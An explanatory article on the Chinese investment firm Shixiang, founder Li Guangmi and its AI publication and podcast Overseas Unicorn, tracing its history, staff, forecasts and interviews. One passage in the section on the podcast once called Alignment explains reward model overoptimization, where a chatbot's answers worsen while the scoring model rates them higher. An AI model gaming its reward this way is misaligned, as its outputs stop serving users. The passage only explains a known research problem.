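# Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), Shixiang (拾象) and Li Guangmi: founding, history and output

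## How Shixiang and Overseas Unicorn began, and who runs them

Shixiang (拾象), known in English as both Shixiang Tech and Shixiang Capital, is an investment and research firm in Beijing. Li Guangmi (李广密) founded the firm and is its chief executive. The firm runs Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽), a free Chinese-language publication that started with profiles of large private technology companies outside China and now mainly covers artificial intelligence. A podcast of the same name has appeared irregularly since March 2023, and its description and episode notes contain much of what the firm has said publicly about its staff and research.

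Overseas Unicorn is a WeChat public account with the ID unicornobserver. WeChat, owned by the Chinese company Tencent, is the app most people in China use to exchange messages and read the news. A public account (also translated "official account") is a channel in the app where a person or organisation publishes articles to subscribers. Anyone can open one, and government bodies, newspapers and companies all use them. *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, written for foreign readers by the China newsletter ChinaTalk, compares the system to the newsletter service Substack. It also notes that WeChat often restricts comments, so readers who want more context than an article gives have to look elsewhere.

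A unicorn is a private company worth at least one billion US dollars. The term dates from 2013 and caught on in China from 2014, according to *独角兽企业成长理论* (解 and 金, 2026), a review of research on how such companies grow. The review's definition also requires that the company be no more than ten years old. Shixiang's interests are wider, since its reported holdings include SpaceX, which was founded in 2002.

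When Shixiang started, the number of unicorns was rising fast. The American investor Elad Gil counted 361 worldwide in June 2019, 487 in October 2020 and 701 in June 2021, using data from the research company CB Insights. Gil (2021) warns in *Unicorn Market Cap, June 2021 (Almost Post-Pandemic Edition)* that the newest unicorns may be missing from the data, so the last figure may be too low.

Two more terms come up in the publication's later years. "Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese name for a large AI model trained on vast amounts of data, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

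### Li Guangmi and the founding of the firm

Li reportedly graduated in 2015 and went straight into the technology, media and telecommunications team at Sequoia China, the venture capital firm now called HongShan. He founded Shixiang in late 2019. These dates come from *Shixiang Capital*, one of a series of investor profiles that the investment fund F4 Fund generates with software for founders seeking funding. The profile cites no source for the biographical details, so they are weaker evidence than an interview with Li or a notice from HongShan would be. It also lists a talk Li gave at HongShan's AI Day in June 2025, which is consistent with a lasting tie to the firm but does not confirm the dates.

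Li's position at Shixiang is better documented. He appears as founder and CEO in the notes to the first episode of 海外独角兽, from March 2023, and as either founder and CEO or just CEO in the notes from January, April and June 2024. If F4 Fund has the year right, Li spent about four years at Sequoia China and left early in the two years when Gil's count of unicorns nearly doubled.

Sources differ somewhat on what sort of firm he set up. According to F4 Fund, it takes stakes in technology companies that are already large, does not usually lead the investment rounds it joins, and has little to do with first-time founders. F4 Fund describes the firm's clients as Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs who want part of their money in technology companies around the world. ZoomInfo's *Shixiang Tech*, a business directory entry, describes a research-driven technology fund that identifies and supports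 innovative entrepreneurs, which sounds like ordinary venture capital. F4 Fund's description is more convincing because it matches the mature companies that the firm reportedly holds.

That clientele largely explains the publication's subject. Private companies do not have to publish accounts the way listed ones do. An entrepreneur in Beijing considering buying into an American company before it listed would have had to piece together its revenue, competitors and prospects from scattered sources, most of them in English. Shixiang had to do that work anyway to invest.

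ZoomInfo and F4 Fund both say the firm has 11 to 50 employees and offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong. F4 Fund also says some of the team work in Silicon Valley. The podcast's April 2026 episode supports this, with four colleagues talking from Beijing and the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Penny and the research team

The notes to that April 2026 episode of 海外独角兽 are the best guide to who does what, because the firm wrote them and they give each speaker's job. They list Penny first, as co-founder of Shixiang and *faqiren* (发起人, "initiator") of Overseas Unicorn. F4 Fund's machine-written summary names only Li as founder and does not mention Penny. The firm's account of its own origins should count for more, so it is fairest to say that Li founded Shixiang with at least one partner, who started the publication.

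The notes do not give Penny's surname or explain what initiating the publication involved. Penny may have had the idea, written the first articles, edited them, or all of these. Still, the title matters for judging how far Overseas Unicorn is Li's own work. Li was its public voice for a long time. He took part in all five podcast episodes released in 2023 and 2024, and the notes to those episodes never name Penny. But the firm does not credit Li there with starting the publication, and an unsigned view in an Overseas Unicorn article is not necessarily his.

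The second speaker, Cage, is the firm's AI research lead and follows what Chinese investors call the primary market (stakes in private companies). Cage is very probably Zhong Kaiqi (钟凯祺). F4 Fund gives Zhong the same title and describes him as Li's co-author on the firm's AGI research and his podcast partner, though neither source gives both names. The third speaker, Feihong, covers the secondary market (shares in listed companies) and follows software and hardware firms worldwide.

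The fourth, Siqi, is head of content for both Shixiang and Overseas Unicorn. Siqi has the longest visible record of anyone in the podcast's credits, having produced the first episode in March 2023, served as supervising producer in 2024, and planned and produced the April 2026 episode with one other person. A colleague called Lavida handled operations on the earlier episodes.

Judging by these job titles, Overseas Unicorn looks like the published side of an investment firm's research desk, with no separate newsroom. Cage and Feihong divide their coverage by the kind of asset an investor can buy, as fund analysts do, whereas magazine reporters would more likely divide it by industry or topic. The only person on the list with a current editorial job holds that job for both the firm and the publication. Shixiang has also moved towards describing Overseas Unicorn this way. In 2023 and 2024 it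 presented the podcast as the joint product of an "investment platform" and an "open-source research platform", as if the two were partners. By April 2026 it described Overseas Unicorn simply as a research platform belonging to Shixiang.

### The first articles

Shixiang gives no founding date for Overseas Unicorn in the undated description of its podcast, 海外独角兽, but it says there that the publication had released nearly 200 in-depth studies over "the past 3 years". The description introduces the podcast as brand new, and the first episode came out on 30 March 2023. Counting back three years from then gives spring 2020, a few months after the firm's reported founding.

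This is an inference, and Shixiang may have rewritten the description around June 2024. The description doesn't mention *Alignment*, the podcast's name until at least January 2024, and its opening words are nearly identical to those of the June 2024 episode notes. If it was rewritten then, three years back would be 2021. A start between early 2020 and the middle of 2021 allows for both readings.

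The same uncertainty affects the figure of nearly 200, which is a count from 2023 or 2024. F4 Fund was still repeating it in September 2026, after years of further articles, so the present total must be a good deal higher. The early pace, nearly 200 studies in three years, was more than one a week, which is a lot for a firm that even now has at most 50 employees.

Most of that early work was about single companies. Shixiang claimed in-depth analyses of more than 150 leading unicorns. If each company had one article, profiles made up at least three quarters of the output. That is also about a fifth of the number of unicorns Gil counted in June 2021, although the firm did not say that every company it had profiled was on such a list. The description includes two other kinds of article: "top-down" views of where an industry was heading, and reports on what the team had learned in Silicon Valley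 from conversations with investors and employees of the big technology companies.

The titles of some profiles, which Shixiang listed as further reading in its 2023 and 2024 episode notes, suggest how they approached companies. One called the video company Runway a factory for AI tools and "the ByteDance of video generation", a comparison with TikTok's owner that was plainly meant for Chinese readers. Another, on the image generator Midjourney, led with its 10 million users and 100 million dollars of revenue in a year. A third, on the AI developer Anthropic, opened with its founders' departure from OpenAI and Google's decision to back it. From such titles, readers could expect answers to an investor's questions about how fast a company was growing, who had founded and backed it, and which familiar business it might come to resemble.

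All three companies work on AI, however, and the articles about them date from after the publication turned to that subject. They are a better guide to the form of a profile than to the range of the early ones. The podcast's reading lists include no profiles from before that turn, so they don't show which companies the publication covered in its first years or how well its judgements of them have held up.

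### Why an investment firm gives its research away

Shixiang calls its research "open-source", a software term for code that anyone may read and reuse. Here it mainly means that the articles are free to read. Investment firms commonly keep their research private, because an insight is worth most to a buyer when other buyers lack it. In its description of 海外独角兽, Shixiang says it wants to close the information gap, presumably between China and the places where the companies are, and to connect with outstanding minds around the world.

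The first reason is public-spirited, and a free account in Chinese of American private companies surely did help readers who could not easily get at the material. The second is more commercial. A firm that buys minority stakes needs companies to let it invest, and it needs to hear things early. Published research gives strangers a reason to talk to it. When Overseas Unicorn held a closed-door discussion of GPT-4 in March 2023, the participants included founders, an AI researcher and people from several other investment firms, among them ZhenFund, Source Code Capital and 5Y Capital. A young firm with no publication probably would not have drawn the same group. Shixiang later posted the full minutes publicly online.

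Free articles also advertise the firm. F4 Fund describes Overseas Unicorn as Shixiang's "open research brand" and the most visible part of the in-house research on which the firm bases its investments. An entrepreneur choosing a firm to invest their money in foreign technology companies can judge Shixiang by several years of published analysis. Shixiang openly promotes its work to this audience; its episode notes from June 2024, for example, promote a stock index it designed. The firm's stated motives may still be sincere, since the same article can inform readers and attract clients.

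There is little outside opinion on the arrangement. ChinaTalk's guide, which it describes as a work in progress, does not include Overseas Unicorn among its recommended accounts. ChinaTalk does discuss a comparable case, Alibaba's in-house research institute, whose reports reach the public through WeChat. It finds the institute's work interesting but advises readers to take the findings "with a grain of salt" because of who owns it. The same advice applies to Shixiang, perhaps more strongly, since an investment firm can profit directly when other people come to share its view of a company.

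Shixiang's published work is free to read, but the firm does not publish everything it knows. An investor has reason to withhold its view of a company while it is still buying or selling. When the podcast returned in April 2026 after a seven-month break, Shixiang wrote that it hoped to bring more of its internal thinking and arguments to the show. This suggests that the public had previously seen its conclusions more often than the disagreements behind them.

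## The turn to large models, 2022 to 2024

By the end of March 2023, Overseas Unicorn had made large models one of its main subjects. In the notes to the first episode of 海外独角兽, Shixiang recommended five WeChat articles, apparently all its own. Two were about OpenAI, and the others were about Anthropic, ChatGPT and the arrival of AGI. The notes give no dates, but the ChatGPT article must have appeared after OpenAI released the product on 30 November 2022. The Anthropic profile mentions Google's backing in its title, so it probably dates from after early February 2023, when that investment became news. One of the OpenAI articles could be older, because it deals with "AIGC", a Chinese industry term for AI-generated content that was already in fashion before ChatGPT came out. So the turn to large models probably began in late 2022 or the first weeks of 2023.

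Overseas Unicorn kept publishing company profiles after it turned to large models. By January 2024 it had profiled Midjourney, Runway, Perplexity and Character.AI, probably in that order, judging by the serial numbers in the articles' links.

The Perplexity profile made the boldest comparison. Its title called Perplexity, which searches the web and writes an answer with links to its sources, more reliable than Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. In June 2024, the notes to Li's podcast conversation called Perplexity the only AI application to have broken out in the past year. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users by the end of 2024, so "only" makes sense if Li was leaving out model developers' own products. *AI in 2025*, from Sequoia Capital, the American firm that HongShan split from, also named AI search as an emerging "killer app" and cited Perplexity's 10 million monthly users.

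Character.AI lets users design chatbots with personalities and talk to them. One Shixiang title called it an engine for human imagination. Another called it a "personalised ChatGPT" and compared it to platforms where users supply the content. That comparison has not held up so well. In August 2024 Google hired back the company's two founders and licensed its technology, and Character.AI gave up building its own large models.

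Midjourney was an odd subject for an investment firm because investors could not buy a stake in it. The Decoder's *Midjourney generates $200 million in revenue and adds Web support with v6* relays a report that the company reached $200 million in revenue with 40 employees and no money from investors. That is twice the figure in Shixiang's headline, so the profile did not exaggerate how fast the business could grow. The choice of Midjourney also suggests that Overseas Unicorn profiled at least some companies for what they showed about the industry.

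### The GPT-4 discussion and a podcast called Alignment

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Five days later Overseas Unicorn held the closed-door discussion that became the first episode of 海外独角兽. More than fifteen people took part in the three-hour discussion. Besides investors, they included Li Zhifei, the founder of the Chinese voice-technology company Mobvoi, and Fu Yao, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Shixiang released the edited recording with a note that the views were the guests' own. The recording's chapter headings give opinions without names, so readers can't tell from them which ones Li Guangmi held.

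Much of the discussion was about what GPT-4 could do in place of people. Participants suggested drawing the model's boundary at the point where it beat the best human, and that GPT could "mass-produce" an unlimited supply of new graduates, which led them to ask whether ChatGPT could cope with office politics. They also discussed whether specialised models could compete with OpenAI's general ones, and whether phones and other devices would need their own chips to run models. One participant argued that open source might be a "false proposition" in the era of large models. Another said that AIGC, a term Shixiang had used in the title of its own OpenAI article, was a typically Chinese way of talking about AI, since the uses of large models went far beyond generating content.

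About six and a half minutes of the edited episode went to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Shixiang phrased the heading as a question about why this matters, without giving an answer there. In June 2024, 扬帆出海, a Chinese site for companies expanding abroad, explained the safety argument in an article about an OpenAI paper: engineers can reason about a car's safety from its parts, but nobody can yet divide a language model into parts they understand. There is also a commercial argument, since a bank would hesitate to rely on a model whose mistakes it could not explain. The participants may have had either or both arguments in mind.

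Shixiang called the new podcast *Alignment*. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, which is a central problem in AI safety. Shixiang did not explain the name in its episode notes and had stopped using it by April 2024. The contents of 海外独角兽 do not suggest a programme about safety. Of the ten chapter headings in the first episode, only the one on interpretability relates directly to safety, and none of the nine in the January 2024 episode does.

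Still, somebody at Shixiang knew the technical meaning. The first reading list included an OpenAI research paper, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, about a standard alignment problem. Developers often train a chatbot using a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Those predictions are imperfect, and if the training goes on too long, the chatbot's answers get worse even as the second model scores them higher. The team probably took a current word from the field it was covering that also suited a show meant to close an information gap between two countries.

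### Angel or devil: the articles on safety

Safety got more attention in the articles of early 2023 than in the podcast. Shixiang ended the title of its Anthropic profile by asking whether AGI was an angel or a devil. The question fits Anthropic's history. Contrary Research, the research arm of an American venture firm, describes a split inside OpenAI over its direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Some staff, including Jack Clark and Chris Olah, who both later helped found Anthropic, worried about "industrial capture", or commercial interests taking over the laboratory's work.

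Another article on the list in 海外独角兽 presented an OpenAI founder's predictions about AGI. Its title put AI safety ahead of scaling laws and a hypothetical GPT-20. The article on the arrival of AGI sounds more relaxed. According to its title, AGI is imperfect, but humans make mistakes too.

No title on the 2024 reading lists mentions safety. The closest is a September 2024 item in which an OpenAI co-founder calls RLHF the secret weapon of superintelligence. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it largely as an alignment method, but the title presents it as a route to more powerful AI. Shixiang picked only a few articles for each list, so it may have published others on safety in those months. The lists do show what it most wanted its listeners to read, which by 2024 was mainly articles about progress,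 costs and products.

### Li's conversations with Zhang Xiaojun

The podcast released nothing for nine months after its first episode. It returned in January 2024 with a conversation between Li and Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), a business writer who had worked at the magazine *Caijing* and then at Tencent News. 海外独角兽 and Zhang's own interview podcast shared the recording, and they shared three more episodes in April, June and September. 海外独角兽 released no other episodes that year. These four are a better guide to Li's opinions than the GPT-4 discussion because he was the only guest. But Shixiang wrote many of the chapter headings as questions, so the headings can't always be read as his forecasts.

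Li's theme in January was a "new Moore's law". The original Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In Li's version, models keep getting more intelligent while computing keeps getting cheaper. The notes give no rate for either, so this is more an analogy than a law. Li also argued that the next generation of models would cost more to train even as the price of chips fell. For example, if computing cost half as much but the next model needed ten times as much of it, training would cost five times as much. Shixiang's written version of the talk called this a hundred-billion-dollar gamble.

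By April, Li was describing AGI as a marathon of infrastructure building. The main bottleneck was now computing power and the construction of data centres, so a laboratory may have to wait for a data centre to be built before it can train its next model. This would help explain why AGI seemed to be getting further away, which the talk also discussed.

Li made two predictions in that conversation that can be partly checked against later notes to 海外独角兽. He warned start-ups that following Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was dangerous. This looks like good advice, because by April 2026 his colleagues were discussing OpenAI's decision to shut Sora down. Li also expected open-source models to destroy the commercial value of closed ones, now that Elon Musk and Google were releasing open models. This was nearly the opposite of the "false proposition" remark at the GPT-4 discussion a year earlier.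 Shixiang no longer seems to believe Li's prediction about open models. In the April 2026 episode, the team expected cheap models to handle 80 per cent of the text that AI processes, but 80 per cent of the spending to go to the top models.

In June Li and Zhang discussed why AI applications had not yet taken off. Li said that neither the models nor the products were good enough, but expected applications to take off soon after GPT-5 arrived. The two also discussed what would happen if OpenAI cut its prices so far that developers could ignore the cost. Li saw start-ups as depending on the big companies more than disrupting them.

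### Self-play as the new scaling law

In the September conversation, Li made his most technical claim, that self-play reinforcement learning is the new scaling law. Shixiang published the conversation on 14 September 2024, just after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Li and Zhang had recorded it two weeks earlier. In the notes to 海外独角兽, Shixiang said that o1 had verified its conjecture and that large models had formally entered the era of self-play reinforcement learning.

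A scaling law is a regular relationship between what developers put into a model and how well it performs. The best-known ones concern pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. A simple form is error = a × C^(−b), where C is the amount of computation and a and b are numbers that researchers fit to their results. If b is 0.05, ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and the next 11 per cent takes ten times as much again. Progress is predictable but gets very expensive. A new scaling law would give developers another way to use computation, with equally dependable gains.

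SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, explains that reinforcement learning needs a question, an answer to check against and a signal for how the model should change. Given an algebra problem, for example, the model might write out sixteen attempts. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and rewards the attempts that match. Training then adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely, and moves on to another problem. Nobody has to supply worked solutions. The hard part is defining the reward, which is easy for algebra but much harder for a business plan.

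Self-play is a form of reinforcement learning in which a system learns by playing against itself. The classic case is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. One of its builders recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* that it started with random moves and ended up much stronger than the original AlphaGo. The program needs no human teacher because the rules of Go determine who has won. Its opponent improves at the same pace as it does, so the games never become too easy.

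Self-play is only one form of reinforcement learning. A model that practises on a fixed set of mathematics problems, for example, has no opponent and doesn't invent its own tasks. Self-play is hard to apply to language because most conversations have no winner. *SPELL*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, showed one way to do it, in which a single model writes questions about long documents, answers them and checks the answers. *From Self-Play to AGI* (2026) points out that Go and poker are closed worlds, and argues that the real obstacle elsewhere is getting a system to organise its own learning.

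OpenAI's announcement of o1 supports the reinforcement learning part of Li's claim. Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language news site, quoted OpenAI's statement that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to refine its chain of thought, correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed. OpenAI also reported that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. 曹 (2024), in *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线*, a long analysis by an AI engineer at Alibaba, took these as two new scaling laws, one for training and one for use. "Law" may be too strong a word, since OpenAI published curves from a mathematics contest without an equation, but Li was right about the direction.

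OpenAI did not mention self-play in the announcement. Wenxuecity acknowledged that there was no detailed technical document and inferred self-play from o1's behaviour, which seemed to fit what people in the industry were saying about the method. This is weak evidence, because ordinary reinforcement learning can also teach a model to correct itself and try again. 曹 simply called o1 a self-play model. The idea was plausible partly because Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had made his name with poker programs that learned through self-play.

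Better evidence came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. In *Emergency Pod*, Labenz discussed R1 and a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, under the heading "Reinforcement Learning Works!" DeepSeek also published its method, which trained R1's reasoning largely on problems whose answers a program could check, without self-play. In *小米MiMo 7B技术报告英中对照版* (2025), Xiaomi's engineers also credit large-scale reinforcement learning for the reasoning of OpenAI's o-series, R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

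R1 shows that a developer could build such a model without self-play, though it does not prove that OpenAI did. Li may have been using the term loosely, for any model that learns from its own attempts. In that sense he was right, but "self-play" then adds nothing to "reinforcement learning". He seems to have dropped the term later. The summary of his December 2025 conversation with Zhang lists the major paradigms as pre-training, reinforcement learning and online learning.

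Li deserves some credit for making the forecast before o1 was released, since many people in September 2024 still thought of progress mainly as bigger pre-training runs. But the press had been writing since July about Strawberry, the secret OpenAI reasoning project that became o1, and Overseas Unicorn had itself published an article on how to take part in the next AI rally once Strawberry came out. Li read the available signs well but was somewhat too specific about what they meant.

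### The GPT-5 forecasts

Li's forecasts about GPT-5 were less accurate. In January 2024 he and Zhang discussed whether it might arrive that year, and in June the notes to 海外独角兽 still described a release at the end of 2024 as possible. OpenAI released it more than seven months later than that, on 7 August 2025. Shixiang had hedged both times, and the June episode covered why GPT-5 was taking so long.

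GPT-5 was also less of a turning point than Li had expected. A week after its release, the hosts of IBM's *Perplexity’s bid for Chrome, Grok Imagine and GPT-5 check-in* discussed complaints that it fell short of the hype and asked whether AI had plateaued. The early reviews collected in *GPT-5的发布与早期评价「Perplexity」* praised its reasoning and coding but criticized its writing, its stability and mistakes in the launch presentation. But the model did well in tests. In *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告*, 蒋, 鲁 and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 Chinese and American models at the University of Hong Kong and ranked GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro highest on olympiad problems.

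In June 2024 Li predicted that new kinds of AI product would take off about six months after GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so that meant about February 2026, and the evidence for his timing is mixed. In April 2026 Li's colleagues said on 海外独角兽 that models had improved almost as much in one quarter as in the whole previous year, and that people who had recently written 70 to 80 per cent of their code by hand now wrote less than 5 per cent that way. They also discussed OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use through their messaging apps. It resembles the agent Li described in April 2024, when he suggested that the AGI era might need no killer app, just an agent available anywhere at any time. In China, though, many people rushed to install OpenClaw and soon uninstalled it.

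But it is hard to credit GPT-5 with this. The April 2026 notes discuss coding tools from several laboratories but do not mention GPT-5. AI coding had also taken off before GPT-5 came out. In the title of a July 2025 interview about AI scientists, a month before the release, Overseas Unicorn was already using the coding tool Cursor as its measure of a big opportunity.

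## Research interviews, predictions and Li's public role, 2025 and 2026

After Li's conversation about o1 in September 2024, the podcast released nothing for nine months. On 12 June 2025, Shixiang uploaded four episodes of 海外独角兽 at once: a forecast about the race between large models in 2025, a discussion of the "main line" of AGI, and interviews with two researchers. Shixiang gives no recording dates, and the upload date is not a reliable indication of when the speakers held these opinions. The forecast was probably recorded around the turn of the year, since June would be late for a forecast about 2025.

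Five more episodes followed, the last in April 2026. Of the nine since the start of 2025, six are interviews with a researcher or a company founder. Overseas Unicorn publishes written versions of some interviews on WeChat in a series called Best Minds. Shixiang also periodically reviews the whole field, a practice that dates back to Li's 2024 conversations with Zhang Xiaojun. The April 2026 episode, which covers the previous quarter, is labeled "AGI memo". The firm also makes annual predictions. Its company profiles have continued and still use familiar comparisons. A 2025 profile of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company led by DeepMind's founder, called it the TSMC of drugmaking, after the Taiwanese firm that makes other companies' chips.

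### Interviews with researchers and founders

Li interviewed Zhang Xiangyu (张祥雨), chief scientist of the Chinese model developer StepFun. Zhang predicted that multimodal reasoning and autonomous learning would be the next two "GPT-4 moments", presumably meaning leaps as obvious as GPT-4. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text, and multimodal reasoning would let it work through a visual problem in steps. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described the difficulty in a talk that appears in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Models could pick out finer details than Lin could, but for a long time could not tell whether something was on the left or the right.

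Xin Huajian (辛华剑), who worked on the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover, talked about formal mathematics, which means writing proofs in a computer language so that a program can check every step. It suits reinforcement learning well because the program can determine exactly whether each attempt is correct. Xin called the result the industrialisation of mathematics.

Two other guests work on biology. Huang Kexin (黄柯鑫) of Stanford built Biomni, an agent that connects a model to biomedical tools and databases, and hopes to use it to find the next billion-dollar molecule. For balance, Overseas Unicorn also interviewed a co-founder of FutureHouse, a research organisation in the same field, who said that an "AI scientist" is not fully automated research.

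Qiao Zhuoran (乔卓然) is a founding scientist at Chai Discovery, an American start-up that OpenAI and the investment firm Thrive backed in 2024 at a valuation of $150 million. Its first model predicted the structure of proteins. Chai-2, released on 30 June 2025, designs antibodies intended to stick to a given target in the body. According to Shixiang's notes, its success rate is 16 per cent without earlier examples for that target, about a hundred times the rate of phage display, an older method that searches large libraries of antibodies carried on viruses. A laboratory could therefore expect about three of 20 designs to work, instead of needing more than 600 candidates to expect one success.

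That is a big gain, but sticking to a target is an early step in making a drug. According to the notes, Chai-2 also cuts the development cycle from months to two weeks, which can only refer to finding candidates, since clinical trials take years. Qiao expected platforms like this to do for drug research what graphics chips did for AI. Lin was more cautious six months later, pointing out that even AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, had not transformed drug development, because somebody still has to run the physical experiments.

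The interviews with founders are closer to sales pitches. Shixiang introduced Memories.ai, founded by two former Meta researchers, as building a "hippocampus" for all AI, a store of visual memory that could search up to ten million hours of video. Chen Kaijie (陈锴杰), the founder of the personal-assistant company Macaron, was more critical of his own product than the interview's introduction, giving it seven or eight points out of a hundred. More usefully, he explained how to train memory as a skill. Most assistants store facts about a user and look them up later, whereas Macaron uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for remembering what turns out to help.

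### The main line of AGI

The title of the "main line" episode is a question: what are AGI's main line and main peak when people agree on so little about large models? Li and Zhang Xiaojun had already used the mountain image on the podcast in April 2024, when they discussed AGI as a climb with two routes, models up the south slope and products up the north. Shixiang's short English summary of the 2025 episode attributes the discussion to unnamed "industry experts", but it reads as a continuation of Li's argument, with the route now running through pre-training, coding and agents.

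These three fit together fairly naturally. Pre-training gives a model broad knowledge. Coding then gives it hard problems whose answers a computer can test, so coding is the best training ground for reinforcement learning outside mathematics. An agent that can write and run programs can also do many other jobs on a computer, from sorting files to analysing accounts.

In ChinaTalk, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese model developer Zhipu, gave a good example of the middle step. Zhipu released its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025 with strong test scores, but when users asked it to build a version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*, the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many realistic programming environments and trained the model in them, rewarding code that worked. Later the model could generate the whole playable game from one request.

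Li's emphasis on coding has held up well. By April 2026 his colleagues were describing coding as the top priority of almost every AI laboratory. Others shared his view in 2025, though. Tang recalled in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) that Zhipu had argued fiercely at the start of 2025 about what should follow chatbots, then bet everything on coding.

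The companion forecast, about how large models might overtake Google, has been less accurate. Its speakers expected coding and agents to help challengers end Google's dominance in how people find information. Zhipu had once made a similar bet that chat would replace search. Tang admitted in January 2026 that many people did start searching with AI models, but Google rebuilt its own product and kept its position.

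### The AGI-Next panel

On 10 January 2026 Li moderated the panel at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu. The panelists were Tang, a Tsinghua professor who had just taken Zhipu public in Hong Kong; Lin; Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent; and Yang Qiang (杨强) of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yang is known for federated learning, a way to train a shared model without pooling everyone's data. The group was unusually senior, and Li's role shows that Chinese researchers accepted being questioned on technical matters by an investor.

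Li began by asking why AI companies were becoming more different from each other. He said that Anthropic had inspired Chinese developers by concentrating on business customers, coding and agents while its rivals tried to do everything. Yao answered that consumers and businesses want different things. Most people use a chatbot as a better search engine and barely notice when it gets smarter, but a business notices at once. Suppose an engineer on $200,000 a year has ten tasks a day. The best model gets eight or nine right and a weaker one five or six. The engineer doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so using the weaker model also means hours of checking. This is why many Americans pay $200 a month for the best model when another costs $20 or $50.

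Li then turned to what might follow reinforcement learning. He suggested that pre-training had already yielded 70 to 80 per cent of its possible gains and reinforcement learning 40 to 50 per cent, though ChinaTalk's translators do not take these figures literally. Yao thought that the next paradigm, models that learn by themselves, was arriving gradually. Claude, for example, had written 95 per cent of the code in its own project. Yao saw imagination as the main obstacle, since nobody had settled what a self-learning system would have to do to convince people. It might need to make money trading, or solve a scientific problem that humans had been unable to solve. Li asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027, and Yao chose OpenAI.

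Tang was sure that a new paradigm would appear in 2026, and Li said he was optimistic too, but for nearly opposite reasons. Tang argued that scaling had become so wasteful that a developer might spend one or two billion on more data and computing and get very little back, which would force researchers to find something better. Li said the leading companies' computing power was growing about tenfold a year, and that with more chips and more experiments somebody would eventually break through.

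Li reported that agents could already work unattended for three to five hours and do one or two days of human work, and that researchers commonly hoped they would manage one or two weeks by the end of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by the evaluator METR in November 2026, provides a rough test. METR found that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That is a little over three working days, so the expectation was too high but not far off. METR also found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would reach a 40-hour week in early 2027.

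Li asked Lin whether start-ups could still build general agents or would lose to the model companies. Lin said the value lay in rare problems that users could find nobody to solve. A start-up exceptionally good at building products might succeed, but a model company could often fix a weakness by training its model further. When Li pressed the point, Lin agreed that reinforcement learning had made such fixes much easier. Tang thought a start-up might have about six months before the model companies caught up.

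Li's last question, which drew the most quoted answers, was how likely a Chinese team was to be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Yao thought the probability quite high if China could make advanced chips, find customers willing to pay and produce more people ready to try unproven ideas. Lin called the question dangerous. Li had to ask twice for a number, and Lin gave 20 per cent, calling even that very optimistic. Lin said American companies had ten to a hundred times as much computing power and used much of it for research, whereas Chinese teams used most of theirs to serve customers. Yang was hopeful about consumer products because China had caught up on the internet in the same way. Tang acknowledged a gap in research but saw more willingness to take risks among researchers born since 1990.

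Li closed by calling for more money and computing power for young researchers, so that China might produce its own Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder. Lin, one of the panellists, has since started a company, Pragmatik Labs (语用科技), which raised tens of millions of dollars at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *林俊旸追上李飞飞* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The investors included the carmaker Geely.

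The two English translations took the discussion well beyond Li's usual Chinese audience, but they differ. ChinaTalk cut a 40-page Chinese transcript by half. In its version, Tang says the gap with American models might be widening, while in the Geopolitechs version he says it may not have narrowed. Li hopes for three to five Sutskevers in one translation and only one in the other. The exact wording of either translation may therefore be unreliable.

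### The last generation of white-collar workers

A few weeks before the summit, Shixiang published 20 predictions for 2026 under the title *AI Best Ideas*. The best known is that "we may be the last generation of white-collar workers". When Shixiang quoted the line in the April 2026 notes to 海外独角兽, it called the prediction very aggressive but added that it was starting to look like something already happening.

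The prediction has no deadline and contains the word "may", so no single year can prove it wrong, but labour-market data can show whether things are moving that way. Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, reported in April that junior hiring had fallen by 7.7 per cent at companies adopting AI, and by as much as 40 per cent in sectors such as wholesale and retail. Employers were promoting existing staff instead. It also cited a LinkedIn count of at least 1.3 million jobs that AI had created in two years, more than it had replaced, though most of the new jobs required much more skill than the disappearing entry-level ones.

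Later research on young workers in the United States is consistent with this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI was driving the decline in youth hiring in Canada, because hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (November 2026) in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*.

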